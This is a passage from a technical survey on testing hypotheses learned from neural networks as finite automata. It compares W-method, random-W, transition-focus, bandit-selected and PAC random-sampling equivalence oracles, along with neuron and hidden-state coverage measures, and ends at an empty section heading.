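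Neither guarantee helps when a network errs only on long inputs. The longest test for the five-state hypothesis has k + 6 symbols. A network that classifies every string of up to 32 symbols correctly therefore passes every suite up to k = 26, and the suite for k = 27 already contains about eight billion tests. Such networks are plausible, since the Parity transformers described earlier failed on strings longer than those in their training data.

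### Numerical outputs and inputs

The completeness proof requires exact comparison of outputs. Hierons and Mousavi study systems whose outputs are measurements, where a test passes if the observed value is close enough to the expected one. They show that the W, Wp and HSI methods can miss faults in such systems.

The proof fails where it pairs states. Suppose two states of the hypothesis have outputs 0.40 and 0.55, and the tester allows a difference of 0.1. The two outputs are too far apart to count as the same, but an observed output of 0.48 is close enough to both, so the tester cannot tell which state the network is in. Hierons and Mousavi restore completeness by requiring a stronger separation between the states of the hypothesis.

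When a network outputs scores, a tester who treats raw scores as equal within a tolerance loses the guarantee unless the states are far enough apart. If a mapper first turns the scores into fixed intervals, as in the TAYSIR entry, the labels either agree or differ, so the original proof applies, but it guarantees only that the labels agree.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic automata and to weighted automata, whose transitions have numerical weights. Learning algorithms for such automata already exist and, like L*, depend on equivalence queries.

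*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) deals with machines that have infinite input alphabets. Each transition depends on a condition on the input, such as whether a number is even. In one example with six conditions and five output formulas, the four values −11, −2, 7 and 14 can stand for all the integers, so a complete suite that uses only these values gives a guarantee for every integer input. But the tester needs a list of the possible conditions and formulas, as well as a bound on the number of states. Analysing a program's source code may supply the list, but a neural network's weights provide no comparable one.

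### Why a trained network has no useful bound

A recurrent network on a real computer always has a bounded number of states, because its hidden state occupies a finite number of bits. The networks in Muškardin's main comparison had two hidden layers of 50 units. If each unit holds one 32-bit number, the hidden state has 2^3200 possible values. A test suite for that many states would be too large to run, and the figure is only an upper bound on the number of states that behave differently.

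Learning gives only a lower bound on the network's number of states, so a five-state hypothesis means that the network has at least five. In one of Muškardin's runs on Tomita 3, the next two hypotheses after the correct five-state automaton had 60 and 350 states. A tester who chose k = 10, thinking it generous, would have set it far too low.

Passing the suite is informative even if the guessed bound is wrong. If the five-state hypothesis passes every test for k = 10, then either it is equivalent to the network or the network has at least 16 states. Vaandrager and Melse's result strengthens the second alternative: at least one of the network's states cannot be reached by an access sequence followed by ten or fewer symbols. Passing therefore rules out many networks with thousands of states, but not one that differs from the hypothesis only after a long input.

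Muškardin concludes that the W-method is often infeasible in practice. According to Kruger and colleagues, a complete suite is useful even when it is too large to run, because it narrows the search to a set of tests that still contains a counterexample if the suite's assumptions hold. A tester can sample from that set, as the random-W method does with longer middle sequences.

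## Randomised tests built from the hypothesis

The random-W method keeps the three parts of a W-method test but draws the middle and the end at random. The tester decides how many tests to run, so the suite doesn't grow exponentially, but the method no longer guarantees completeness.

### The random-W method, line by line

The method takes a hypothesis and two numbers, n and r. In Muškardin's pseudocode it works as follows:

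1. Start with an empty set of tests.
2. List one access sequence for each state of the hypothesis.
3. Compute a characterisation set W.
4. For each access sequence, do the following n times: append r random symbols, append a random member of W, and add the result to the set.
5. Return the set.

For state C of the five-state Tomita 3 hypothesis and r = 4, one test might consist of the access sequence 10, the walk 0110 and the suffix 10. The hypothesis rejects the resulting string, 10011010, because it ends in a single 1 followed by a single 0. If the network accepts it, the learner has a counterexample. When the wrapper steps through the string, the tester can also compare outputs after each earlier symbol, so one run checks eight outputs.

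### Choosing n

The number of tests is n times the number of states, minus any duplicates.

| n | Five-state hypothesis | 350-state hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3,500 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 105,000 |
| 1,400 | 7,000 | 490,000 |

A fixed n gives small hypotheses the fewest tests, although they may need the most. In one of Muškardin's runs, the five-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 was not refuted until test 1,428. A suite with n = 200 has only 1,000 tests for five states, so it could have ended the learning before that point. He writes that the first network error took up to 7,000 tests to find, which corresponds to n = 1,400 for five states. The same n would be excessive for 350 states. It is more sensible to fix the total number of tests and divide it by the number of states, which gives n = 20 for 7,000 tests and 350 states.

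If a fraction q of the possible tests from a state fail, n random tests from that state find a counterexample with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/q tests. If only one of the 1,024 binary walks of ten symbols from a state reveals a difference, that means about 3,070 tests from that state. If only one of three suffixes exposes the difference after that walk, it takes three times as many.

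The oracle stops at the first failure, so the order of the tests affects how many it runs. The pseudocode doesn't specify an order. Shuffling the tests is better than finishing one state before starting the next, because the state whose tests reveal a failure may be the last one.

### Choosing r

The walk has to be long enough to reach the difference. The four-state hypothesis for Tomita 3, which merges B and D, shows how much this matters. Suppose the network has learnt the language correctly and the tester compares outputs after every symbol. These are the shares of random-W tests that fail:

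| r | From A | From B | From C | From E | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 14.1% | 28.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 26.3% | 33.1% | 0% | 20.4% |
| 20 | 32.0% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 0% | 24.4% |

With r = 1, the method cannot find the error however large n is. With r = 2, only tests from C can fail, and the tester needs n = 23 to find a counterexample with 95% probability. With r = 10, n = 4 is enough. The longer walks also use fewer symbols in total, about 190 compared with 370.

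The gain levels off because E is a trap state. Tests that start in E never fail in this example, and longer walks from the other states are more likely to end there. For the five-state hypothesis, 78% of tests are in E after a walk of ten symbols, and 94% after twenty.

A fixed r also limits the length of the tests. For the five-state hypothesis, no test is longer than r + 5 symbols. If the network was trained on strings of up to 32 symbols, r = 20 is too small to test it on longer ones. With a very small r, the tests also soon repeat. There are only 12 different tests per state for r = 2, compared with 3,072 for r = 10.

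Drawing the length of each walk at random avoids having to choose a single length. Kruger and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on small test suites, use a geometric distribution in which each length is half as likely as the one before. With this setting, seven walks in eight have at most three symbols, and about one in a thousand has more than ten. This suits software whose faults lie close to known states. A tester who suspects that a network fails on long inputs needs a distribution that produces long walks more often.

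### The random suffix

The W-method tries every suffix after each middle sequence, whereas random-W tries only one. This takes fewer tests, but a test can reach an unknown state and miss it because the chosen suffix doesn't expose it. For Tomita 3, a third of the tests end with ε, the empty suffix. If the wrapper records the output after every symbol, the tester can drop ε from W, since a test that continues with 0 or 10 checks the same outputs and more.

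A wrapper that passes whole sequences to a transformer and records one output needs ε. It also misses any disagreement that appears during the walk and disappears before the end. Running some of the prefixes as separate tests can catch some of these disagreements.

### The transition-focus method

Muškardin developed a different method for his 28-symbol balanced-parentheses language. It takes a number of tests n, a test length L and a probability p. The whole suite contains n tests, regardless of the size of the hypothesis.

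The tester starts each test by resetting the network and putting the hypothesis in its start state. It then chooses up to L symbols, one at a time. With probability p, it picks a random symbol that leaves the hypothesis in its current state. Otherwise, it picks a random symbol that moves the hypothesis to a different state. After each symbol, the tester compares the outputs of the network and the hypothesis, and returns the sequence so far if they differ. The tests use neither access sequences nor a characterisation set.

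The tester chooses p according to where errors seem likely. In the language of balanced parentheses, only parentheses should change the state, because letters do not affect nesting depth. A uniform choice picks a parenthesis 2 times in 28, so a test of 20 symbols contains between one and two on average. With p = 0.2, the expected number is 16, as long as the hypothesis stays out of trap states. The tester does not have to list the important symbols, because the hypothesis shows which ones change its state. On a network trained on this language, the method refuted each hypothesis within 14 tests, while random-W needed between 15 and 354, with an average of about 166.

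It works less well if the belief is wrong. A network that loses count after a long run of letters would rarely fail with p = 0.2, because such runs hardly ever occur. A larger p would make them common.

The pseudocode also doesn't handle trap states, which have no transition to another state, so with probability 1 − p the tester has to choose from an empty list. An implementation can choose any symbol instead, or end the test. If the test continues, the rest of it checks only whether the network keeps rejecting, and such checks can take up much of the suite. In balanced parentheses, a closing parenthesis at the start can never be matched, so a correct hypothesis moves to a trap state. With p = 0.2, two tests in five begin with a closing parenthesis. A reasonable compromise is to end most tests on entering a trap and let a few continue, since the network may eventually start accepting again.

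The method is a poor fit for Tomita 3. Apart from the trap, only state A has a symbol that leaves the state unchanged, so p matters only there. If the tester chooses uniformly whenever a list is empty, a test with p = 0.2 reaches the trap after about 9 symbols on average, compared with 11 for uniformly random symbols. With L = 50, more than 80% of all symbols would test the trap.

### Why a success makes the next one easier

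In the Tomita 3 run mentioned above, the random-W method needed 1,428 tests to refute the five-state hypothesis but only 4 to 124 to refute each of the next six. Muškardin attributes this to the larger hypothesis containing more information about the network's structure.

Each new state adds an access sequence, so later tests can start from a state that earlier tests had to reach by chance. The counterexample also adds a suffix to W, which can help later tests distinguish states that used to look alike. For example, when the learner separated B and D, it added the access sequence 100 and the suffix 10.

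The advantage depends on how deep the new states lie. Suppose only one sequence of five binary symbols exposes an error, starting from a state whose access sequence has 12 symbols. A random walk from the start has a 1 in 131,072 chance of following the whole path, while a test that begins at the right state has a 1 in 32 chance. If the tester spreads the tests evenly over 350 states, the average chance per test is about 1 in 11,200, still nearly 12 times better than the random walk. But if the access sequence has only three symbols, the random walk has a 1 in 256 chance, and spreading the tests over 350 states makes the search much slower.

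The test counts may also be low because a new hypothesis rests on few observations and may be wrong about many strings, in which case any method would refute it quickly. This is probably not the whole explanation. In a comparison run on the same language, the learner used random words chosen without regard to the hypothesis, and after its first network error it still needed 20,143 and 30,111 tests to find the next two counterexamples. The two runs went through different hypotheses, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the errors lie near the new states and that starting there helps.

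Finding one counterexample does not always make the next easier to find. A network may contain something like Moore's combination lock, where a particular sequence of twenty symbols leads to an error and every output before that is correct. Because the outputs do not reveal partial progress through the sequence, a random test from the right state finds the error about once in a million attempts. Counterexamples from other parts of the network do not improve those odds, and they reduce the share of tests that start from the right state.

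Counterexamples that are easy to find may also fail to improve the model. If no finite automaton matches the network, the learner can keep adding states without coming closer to a usable model. Muškardin describes one network from the TAYSIR competition on which learning entered a practically infinite loop. Stopping it at various points produced equally accurate models. The number of tests per counterexample therefore measures how easy the search is and doesn't show how close learning is to finishing.

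When the hypothesis has one state, the only access sequence is ε and every symbol leaves the state unchanged, so both methods amount to testing random words.

### Smaller suites and a bandit that chooses among them

The random-W method draws from a very large set of possible tests, most of which reveal nothing. Kruger and colleagues raise the chance of drawing a useful one by restricting the symbols in the middle part, as in their coffee-machine example. They propose three rules for choosing the symbols, which they call experts:

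- The active-inputs expert keeps a symbol if, somewhere in the hypothesis, it leads to a different state that is not a trap.
- The future expert makes this choice separately for each starting state and keeps only the symbols that are active within a few steps of it. It suits protocols whose opening handshake uses messages that never matter again.
- The components expert divides the hypothesis into groups of closely connected states and uses the symbols on the transitions within each group.

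The last two symbols of the middle part stay unrestricted. For balanced parentheses with k = 5, the active-inputs expert keeps only the two parentheses and cuts the number of middle sequences from about 500 million to about 25,000. For the five-state Tomita 3 hypothesis, it does not reduce the number, because both 0 and 1 are active.

Kruger and colleagues treat the choice among the resulting suites as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each of N suites has a weight w, initially 1. For every test, the algorithm chooses suite e with probability

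prob(e) = (1 − γ) · w(e) / (sum of all weights) + γ / N

The constant γ, set to 0.2, gives each of the N suites at least a γ/N chance of being chosen. Here N is 4, counting the three experts and the unrestricted suite, so the minimum is 5%. When a test from suite e produces a counterexample, the algorithm multiplies w(e) by exp(γ / (N · prob(e))). A test that passes leaves the weights unchanged. Dividing by prob(e) makes the increase larger for suites that were less likely to be chosen.

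The weights change slowly. The first counterexample raises the probability of choosing the suite that found it from 25% to about 28%, and ten in a row from the same suite raise it to about 51%. Kruger and colleagues left industrial models with fewer than 15 states out of one experiment because the algorithm needs time to learn which expert works best.

They compared the mixture with a randomised version of the hybrid ADS method that always uses the full alphabet. The industrial models describe components of chip-making machines made by ASML.

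| Models | States | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 industrial ASML models | 25–289 | 10–177 | The mixture learned 12 models in at least 80% of runs, the baseline 3 |
| 38 protocol implementations | 15–133 | 7–22 | The mixture needed slightly fewer symbols and resets |
| 27 random machines | 20–60 | 11–31 | Little difference |

Each run on the ASML models had a budget of 100 million symbols. The mixture had a much larger advantage over the baseline on models that Kruger and colleagues had designed to match the experts. On one with 28 states, it needed about 620,000 symbols and resets, compared with 90 million for the baseline. But the results on random machines show that the benefit comes from structure that the experts can recognise. In two industrial models that Kruger and colleagues examined more closely, the two methods performed similarly while the hypotheses were small and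 diverged only as the hypotheses grew.

### Using knowledge about errors

Besides ending a test at the first permanent error, Kruger and colleagues (2026) let the tester supply a reference, an automaton that accepts the sequences believed not to end in an error. A reference is sound if every sequence it excludes produces an error. The tester can then stop a test just before the error instead of just after it.

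They illustrate this with a toy version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. One suite has seven tests with 18 symbols in total. Ending each test at its first error reduces the total to 11 symbols. Using a reference that describes the errors exactly leaves one test of two symbols.

Using a reference greatly reduced the number of symbols needed to learn real models. For an ASML model with 115 states, learning with an exact reference took 8,368 symbols on average. Without the reference, the learner that stops at errors had found only 73 states when it exceeded a budget of one million symbols, and the standard learner had found only 27. The shorter tests account for only part of this saving, because Kruger and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm to use the reference.

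A wrong reference can make a learner that assumes soundness return an incorrect model without reporting a problem. This happened in 55.6% of runs when four transitions were redirected in an exact reference for the TLS models, and in 87.1% of runs with references learned from recorded logs. Mixing the shortened tests with tests that do not rely on the reference is safer, because the combined suite keeps its completeness guarantee for systems with permanent errors.

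For a neural network, the obvious reference would be the training language. If that were Tomita 3, the tester would never run strings that begin with 101, and the learned automaton would reject them even if the network accepted some.

### Mutation-based selection

A tester can also improve the tests by selecting those that detect particular faults. In mutation testing, the tester makes altered copies of the hypothesis, called mutants, and prefers tests on which many mutants give a different output from the original. One possible mutant of the five-state hypothesis stays in B on input 1, and the string 110 detects it.

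Redirecting one transition at a time gives 40 mutants of this hypothesis, but 244,300 of a hypothesis with 350 states and two symbols. In their review of earlier work, Kruger and colleagues write that mutation testing performs well on models with fewer than 100 states but takes too much computation for large ones. A hypothesis learned from a network could pass 100 states after a single counterexample. Redirecting transitions adds no states, so a tester looking for unknown states in a network would need mutants with extra states.

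Kruger and colleagues also cite earlier benchmarks in which randomised test suites outperformed fixed orderings on average and often found counterexamples sooner than complete suites did. These results support using random-W rather than running the W-method's tests in order, though the benchmarks covered conventional systems.

### Whether the gains carry over to networks

Kruger and colleagues evaluated the bandit and the error-aware tests on models of software and protocols, and they also evaluated the error-aware tests on runtime monitors. Neither evaluation included neural networks. Da Silva and Yovine work with neural networks, but they answer equivalence queries with random samples instead of tests based on the hypothesis.

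The smaller suites would help with a network only if symbols that are inactive in the hypothesis were also largely inactive in the network. A protocol implementation may contain code that ignores a message, but a recurrent network updates its hidden state on every symbol, so an irrelevant one may still push it slightly towards an error. The alphabet would also have to be large, since little can be removed from an alphabet of two symbols.

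The bandit needs many counterexamples. L* took only nine to reach 431 states in the Tomita 3 run, which would barely have changed the bandit's weights. KV usually adds one state per counterexample, so it would give the bandit much more feedback. Ending tests at an error requires the network to reject every extension of a word it rejects, which training does not guarantee. The experiments also suggest that the gain will be small if the extra states created by the network's mistakes are structured more like random machines than like protocols.

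### Which method to use

In TAYSIR, Muškardin and his co-workers added the validation sequences to their tests. This is a good first step with any method, because the tester has usually run the network on those sequences already. After that, the choice of method depends mainly on the shape of the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Suitable tests |
|---|---|
| One state | Random words of varied length, since there is no structure to use |
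| A few states and a small alphabet, as in Tomita 3 | Random-W with hundreds or thousands of walks per state and varied r |
| Many symbols that leave the state unchanged, as in balanced parentheses | Transition-focus with a small p, then random-W |
| A trap state that absorbs most walks | Random-W, ending most tests at the trap and letting some continue |
| Hundreds of states | Random-W with a fixed total budget, in shuffled order |
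| A large alphabet and many rounds of learning | Several restricted suites chosen by a bandit, including the unrestricted one |

The tester can also change methods between rounds. For a language like balanced parentheses, transition-focus tests can refute early hypotheses with little compute. If they find no counterexample, the tester should also run random-W before accepting the hypothesis, because random-W starts from every state and can find errors that transition-focus tests would miss with a poor choice of p.

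## How guided search differs from random sampling

A guided tester uses the hypothesis both to choose each test and to check the result. A random-word oracle draws its words from a probability distribution fixed in advance and uses the hypothesis only to check the results.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, learned automata from neural networks using an oracle that replaces equivalence queries with statistical tests. Angluin had already proposed this replacement, according to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Unlike simply trying some random words, the method uses a formula to set the number of tests, which gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

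### Where the number of tests comes from

Let D be the distribution from which the oracle draws its words. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that a word drawn from D is a counterexample. The tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the acceptable risk that the oracle accepts a hypothesis with a larger one. (In PAC formulas, ε is an error rate and not the empty sequence, δ is a probability and not the transition function, and r is the number of the round and not the length of a walk.)

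*Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) shows that a hypothesis with error above ε passes one random test with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

Each round gives the oracle another chance to accept a bad hypothesis. The formula therefore allows a risk of δ/2 in round 1, δ/4 in round 2 and δ/2^r in round r. These risks add up to at most δ, however many rounds there are. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2^r and solving for m gives

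m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + r ln 2)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, round 1 requires 5,299 tests, round 2 requires 5,992 and round 3 requires 6,685. Each further round adds about 693, so round 10 requires 11,537. Halving δ also adds about 693 tests, whereas halving ε doubles the total. Mayr used ε = δ = 0.05 in most of his experiments, which requires 74 tests in round 1.

The formula contains neither the number of states nor the size of the alphabet. It also holds when no finite automaton matches the network, in which case the W-method has no valid bound on the number of states.

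Random sampling requires fresh words in every round. The learner revises its hypothesis to fit a counterexample from the previous sample, so a test that reused those words would not be independent of the revised hypothesis.

### What the guarantee covers

The risk δ applies to the whole procedure. If a tester repeated the learning many times with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, at most 1% of the runs would accept a hypothesis with an error above 0.1%. This does not mean that a particular accepted hypothesis has a 99% probability of being correct.

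The error also weights each word by how often D produces it. A hypothesis can satisfy the bound and still be wrong about infinitely many words, so a counterexample found later does not contradict the guarantee. Muškardin warns that a PAC-learned model may have an error above ε on inputs that follow a different pattern, and that other test methods may refute it quickly, as they did in his experiments.

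Mayr trained one network to recognise valid sequences of actions on a shopping site, and it misclassified only about one in 16,000 test sequences. Yet it accepted a sequence in which a customer adds a product, empties the cart and then buys, which is an error because the site does not allow purchases from an empty cart. Most of the automata he learned from the network reject this sequence, so it is also a counterexample to them that the learner never received.

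Testers commonly draw the length of each word from an exponential distribution and its symbols from a uniform one. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, notes that a learner will miss any property of words that this procedure rarely produces. He trained a network on words that contain the digits 12345 in order, with letters scattered among them. One learned automaton returned to its start state after a wrong digit instead of rejecting the word permanently, so it accepted words that went on to contain 12345. Only 24 of the 8,928 test words (about 0.3%) had this pattern, and the oracle allowed an error of up to 1%.

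When Zuurmond repeated the learning 200 times, 119 runs recovered the intended language. He reports that the mistake disappeared once he lowered δ from 0.05 to 0.01. By the formula, this adds only 161 tests per round. If the pattern is as rare in the samples as in the test set, the extra tests reduce the chance of missing it by about a third, which hardly explains why the mistake disappeared.

### Why guided tests carry no such guarantee

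The derivation requires one fixed distribution. In guided testing, the hypothesis determines which sequences the tester can draw, so the distribution changes whenever the learner revises the hypothesis.

Within one round, the calculation still works. If a hypothesis passes m tests from the random-W method, the tester can conclude that it errs on few of the sequences that random-W would generate from it. But that set of sequences depends on the hypothesis, so it changes when the hypothesis does. With the five-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 and walks of 20 symbols, every test has between 20 and 25 symbols. If the tester compares only final outputs, passing these tests does not bound the error on words of 10 or 100 symbols.

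In principle, the tester could correct for this by weighting each result by how much more or less often D would produce the same sequence. But weighting cannot correct for sequences that the guided method never generates, which are the great majority when walks have a fixed length.

Da Silva and Yovine meet the same problem when learning languages with nested structure. While learning, their algorithm happens to run the network on some badly nested sequences. If the network accepts even one, its language is not purely well nested. But the share it accepts gives no PAC bound on its behaviour across all badly nested sequences, because earlier counterexamples influenced which ones the learner tried. They write that such a bound would need a separate sampler with a fixed distribution. Their equivalence oracle has such a sampler, and they use it with the formula above on transformers.

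Counterexamples need no such care, since each one refutes the hypothesis however the tester came to try it.

### Inputs that random words rarely contain

Choosing symbols uniformly at random can leave nesting largely untested in the balanced-parentheses language, whose alphabet has 26 letters and two brackets. A word of 12 symbols contains 12 × 2/28 ≈ 0.86 brackets on average, and 41% of such words contain none. A word needs at least four brackets in the right order to test nesting.

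The length distribution makes a large difference, even with the same average. These are the chances that a random word is balanced and reaches a given depth of nesting:

| Depth reached | Always 12 symbols | Random length, average 12 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 31 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 520 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

The last column assumes that the word ends with the same probability after every symbol. This produces some long words, which can contain more brackets.

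Suppose the network has learnt the language correctly, while the hypothesis handles two levels of nesting and rejects everything deeper. With words of random length, the hypothesis has an error of about 0.011%, well within the limit of 0.1%, and passes all 5,299 tests of round 1 with a probability of 54%. With words of exactly 12 symbols, it passes more than 99% of the time. The oracle's guarantee holds in both cases, although the hypothesis is wrong about every balanced word with three or more levels.

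A tester who knows that brackets matter can draw them more often. If half of all symbols drawn are brackets, 1 in 148 words of 12 symbols is balanced and nested at least three levels deep, and the PAC guarantee still holds for the new distribution. Guided search gets this knowledge from the hypothesis, so the tester doesn't need it in advance. A fair evaluation therefore compares guided search with the best distribution the tester could have chosen beforehand.

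Trap states cause a similar shortage. In Tomita 3, only about 0.3% of uniformly sampled 50-symbol words end outside the trap, so a batch of 5,299 contains about 16 such words. The rest test only whether the network rejects. Muškardin lists automata with trap states among the cases where fixed sampling does badly. Guidance helps little with Tomita 3, though, because most long random-W walks also end in the trap.

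Random sampling becomes slower at finding counterexamples as the hypothesis improves. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav note in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) that finding a difference may take a long time if the automaton and the network are already similar. When one word in a million is a counterexample, the tester needs about a million random words on average to find one.

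### Visible steps and combination locks

Whether guidance helps find a hard-to-reach state depends on what can be observed from the network along the way. Suppose the alphabet again has 28 symbols and the state lies at the end of one particular sequence of five, with any wrong symbol ending the attempt. A random word starts with that sequence about once in 17 million (28^5) tries.

If the network gives a new output after each correct symbol, each step becomes a state of the hypothesis, and the search can continue from that state. Finding each correct symbol takes about 28 tries, so finding all five takes about 140.

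In this ideal case, the equivalence tests contribute little. L* fills its observation table by trying every symbol from every known state, so it would find all five steps without them. If the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", some of the steps may look alike, and the learner then needs counterexamples to separate them.

Guided tests are more useful when the output changes a little later. Suppose it changes only after the second and fifth symbols, so the learner's one-symbol extensions miss both changes. A tester that starts from the right state each time needs about 28² = 784 tries to find the first two symbols and 28³ = 21,952 to find the other three. If the tests are spread evenly over a hypothesis with 20 states, the total is about 450,000, still 38 times fewer than the 28⁵ ≈ 17 million needed to guess all five symbols at once.

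In a true combination lock, the output stays the same until the fifth symbol, so the hypothesis has no states partway through the sequence, and guided search still needs about 17 million tries from the right state to find it. If the lock begins at the network's start state, plain random words would find the sequence 20 times sooner than guided tests spread over 20 states.

Muškardin correctly names combination locks as another weakness of fixed sampling, but his guided methods share it until a test has opened the lock once. After that, a second fault that branches off after the fourth symbol may be only one or two symbols away from a known state. The network's hidden state may well change at every step of the lock, but a tester who sees only outputs cannot use those changes.

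### What random testing does well

Random testing is easy to set up because it needs no access sequences or characterisation set, and the same code works for a hypothesis of any size. It is also easy to run in parallel. Because the words do not depend on the hypothesis, the tester can draw separate samples for the first ten rounds and run them all on the network before learning starts. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is about 84,000 words. A guided tester has to wait for each hypothesis before generating the next test suite.

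For small models, random words often suffice. Mayr trained a network on a language whose minimal automaton has two states, and his learner returned the correct automaton in all 100 runs, with various values of ε and δ. Zuurmond's learner recovered a seven-state language with ε = 0.01, and the automaton did not reproduce the few mistakes the network made. Random words can also find network errors. In five of Zuurmond's 200 runs on the 12345 language, the automaton reproduced at least one of the network's misclassifications. Muškardin acknowledges that random testing has worked efficiently on many systems, with or without PAC guarantees.

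If the tester runs the whole random sample without stopping at the first failure, the share of failing words also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the hypothesis is wrong under D. This estimate is especially useful if D resembles the inputs the network will receive in use.

Such an estimate matters when learning stops early. Mayr limits the number of states and the length of queries, so the last hypothesis may have failed its final test. If k of m words failed, he shows how to calculate an error bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

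ε* = (ln C(m, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m. With three failures in 6,685 tests and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.44%, about ten times the observed failure rate of 0.045%. The formula is simple but conservative, and a standard exact binomial calculation gives 0.15%.

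## How guided search differs from coverage measures and from searching the network's internals

Guided search uses the hypothesis to choose tests, while two other approaches use the values inside the network. Coverage-based testing measures how much of the network a set of tests has exercised, and white-box search uses the hidden states of a recurrent network to look for counterexamples.

### Three measures called coverage

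In software testing, coverage is the share of a program's parts that the tests have run. When a tester compares a network with a hypothesis, "coverage" can refer to three kinds of part.

| What the tester counts | What a full score means | Does the measure supply the expected output? |
|---|---|---|
| States and transitions of the hypothesis | The tests have taken the hypothesis through every transition | Yes, the hypothesis predicts the output of every test |
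| Neurons whose activation has exceeded a threshold | Every neuron has been active in at least one test | No |
| Regions of the hidden-state space that the tests have visited | At least one hidden state in every region has occurred | Only if the tester also records an output and transitions for each region |

A small hypothesis is easy to cover fully. For example, the single string 0111000010101 takes the five-state hypothesis for Tomita 3 through all ten of its transitions. But full coverage is weak evidence that a hypothesis is correct, since the four-state hypothesis passed tests that covered all its transitions and was still wrong. Guided methods therefore use the hypothesis to propose inputs and predict the answers, instead of aiming for a coverage score, so they don't need labelled data.

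*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart of statement coverage, which counts the lines of a program that the tests have run. A neuron counts as covered once its activation exceeds a threshold, which was 0.25 in one of the experiments. Neuron coverage doesn't measure whether an output is correct, so DeepXplore runs several networks built for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

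Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the data. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The full test set for a malware-detection task covered 100%. Full coverage is also a weak requirement, because it treats each neuron separately. In principle, one input could activate every neuron in a network of 100 neurons, but it would test only one of the 2^100 possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

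Later coverage criteria are finer, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) lists several. One, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's usual range of activations into k sections and counts the sections reached. Another, boundary coverage, counts activations outside that range. The reasoning behind such criteria, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), is that neuron states rare on familiar inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones.

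### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

Most of the evidence is unfavourable to coverage measures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared the coverage of test sets with their share of adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network) and found no moderate or strong positive correlation for five structural criteria. A smaller experiment tested Sign-Sign Coverage, a more elaborate criterion, on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. Differences in set size cannot explain this result because all the sets were the same size, but it comes from only one network, one dataset and one method of attack.

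*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults directly and similarly concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead tested whether networks on which a test set achieves higher coverage are more robust, and found no such relationship. It also found that the coverage criteria correlate with one another, so a tester may learn little more from combining several than from using one.

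Coverage-driven tests can still be useful despite a low correlation. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier result that a coverage-driven method uncovers fewer defects than one that follows the network's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. They found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had uncovered. The two methods may therefore find different kinds of defect, and a tester who used only the gradient-based one could miss some.

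In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question both the design and the evaluation of NLC, a 2023 coverage criterion based on how the activations in a layer vary together. They observe that adding a test can lower the NLC score and that the order of the tests can affect it, neither of which should happen with a coverage measure. Transition coverage has neither problem as long as the hypothesis stays the same. They also doubt the ranking of test suites used as ground truth in the original evaluation of NLC.

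*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines neuron coverage in much larger networks, where the amount of computation becomes a problem. According to the paper, the computation for Sign-Sign Coverage grows with the square of the number of neurons and roughly with the square of the number of tests. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 tests, it takes on the order of 10^14 operations.

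The correlation studies mainly concern image classifiers, and none compares a recurrent network with an automaton. They give no reason to expect that high neuron coverage would reveal errors in a hypothesis, but they don't rule it out.

### Regions of hidden states

A coverage measure for recurrent networks can count the regions that their hidden states visit. *DeepStellar*, a 2019 tool by Du and colleagues, builds an abstract model of a recurrent network's states and transitions and defines coverage on that model. The score depends on how the tester divides the state space. With a single region, any test scores 100%. If the tester cuts each of 50 dimensions into two intervals, there are 2^50 regions, and no test suite could cover them all.

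Recording the output and transitions of each region turns the division into an automaton, which can predict outputs. Omlin and Giles did this in 1996 with equal intervals. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried it on their own networks with two intervals per dimension. After 1,000 seconds, the automata often had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete, so they could not fully process most strings of 1,000 symbols. On the strings they could process, they were often more than 99% accurate. Weiss and colleagues point out that this accuracy may mean little, because with so many regions, each explored hidden state may have had its own region.

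### The refinement-based oracle

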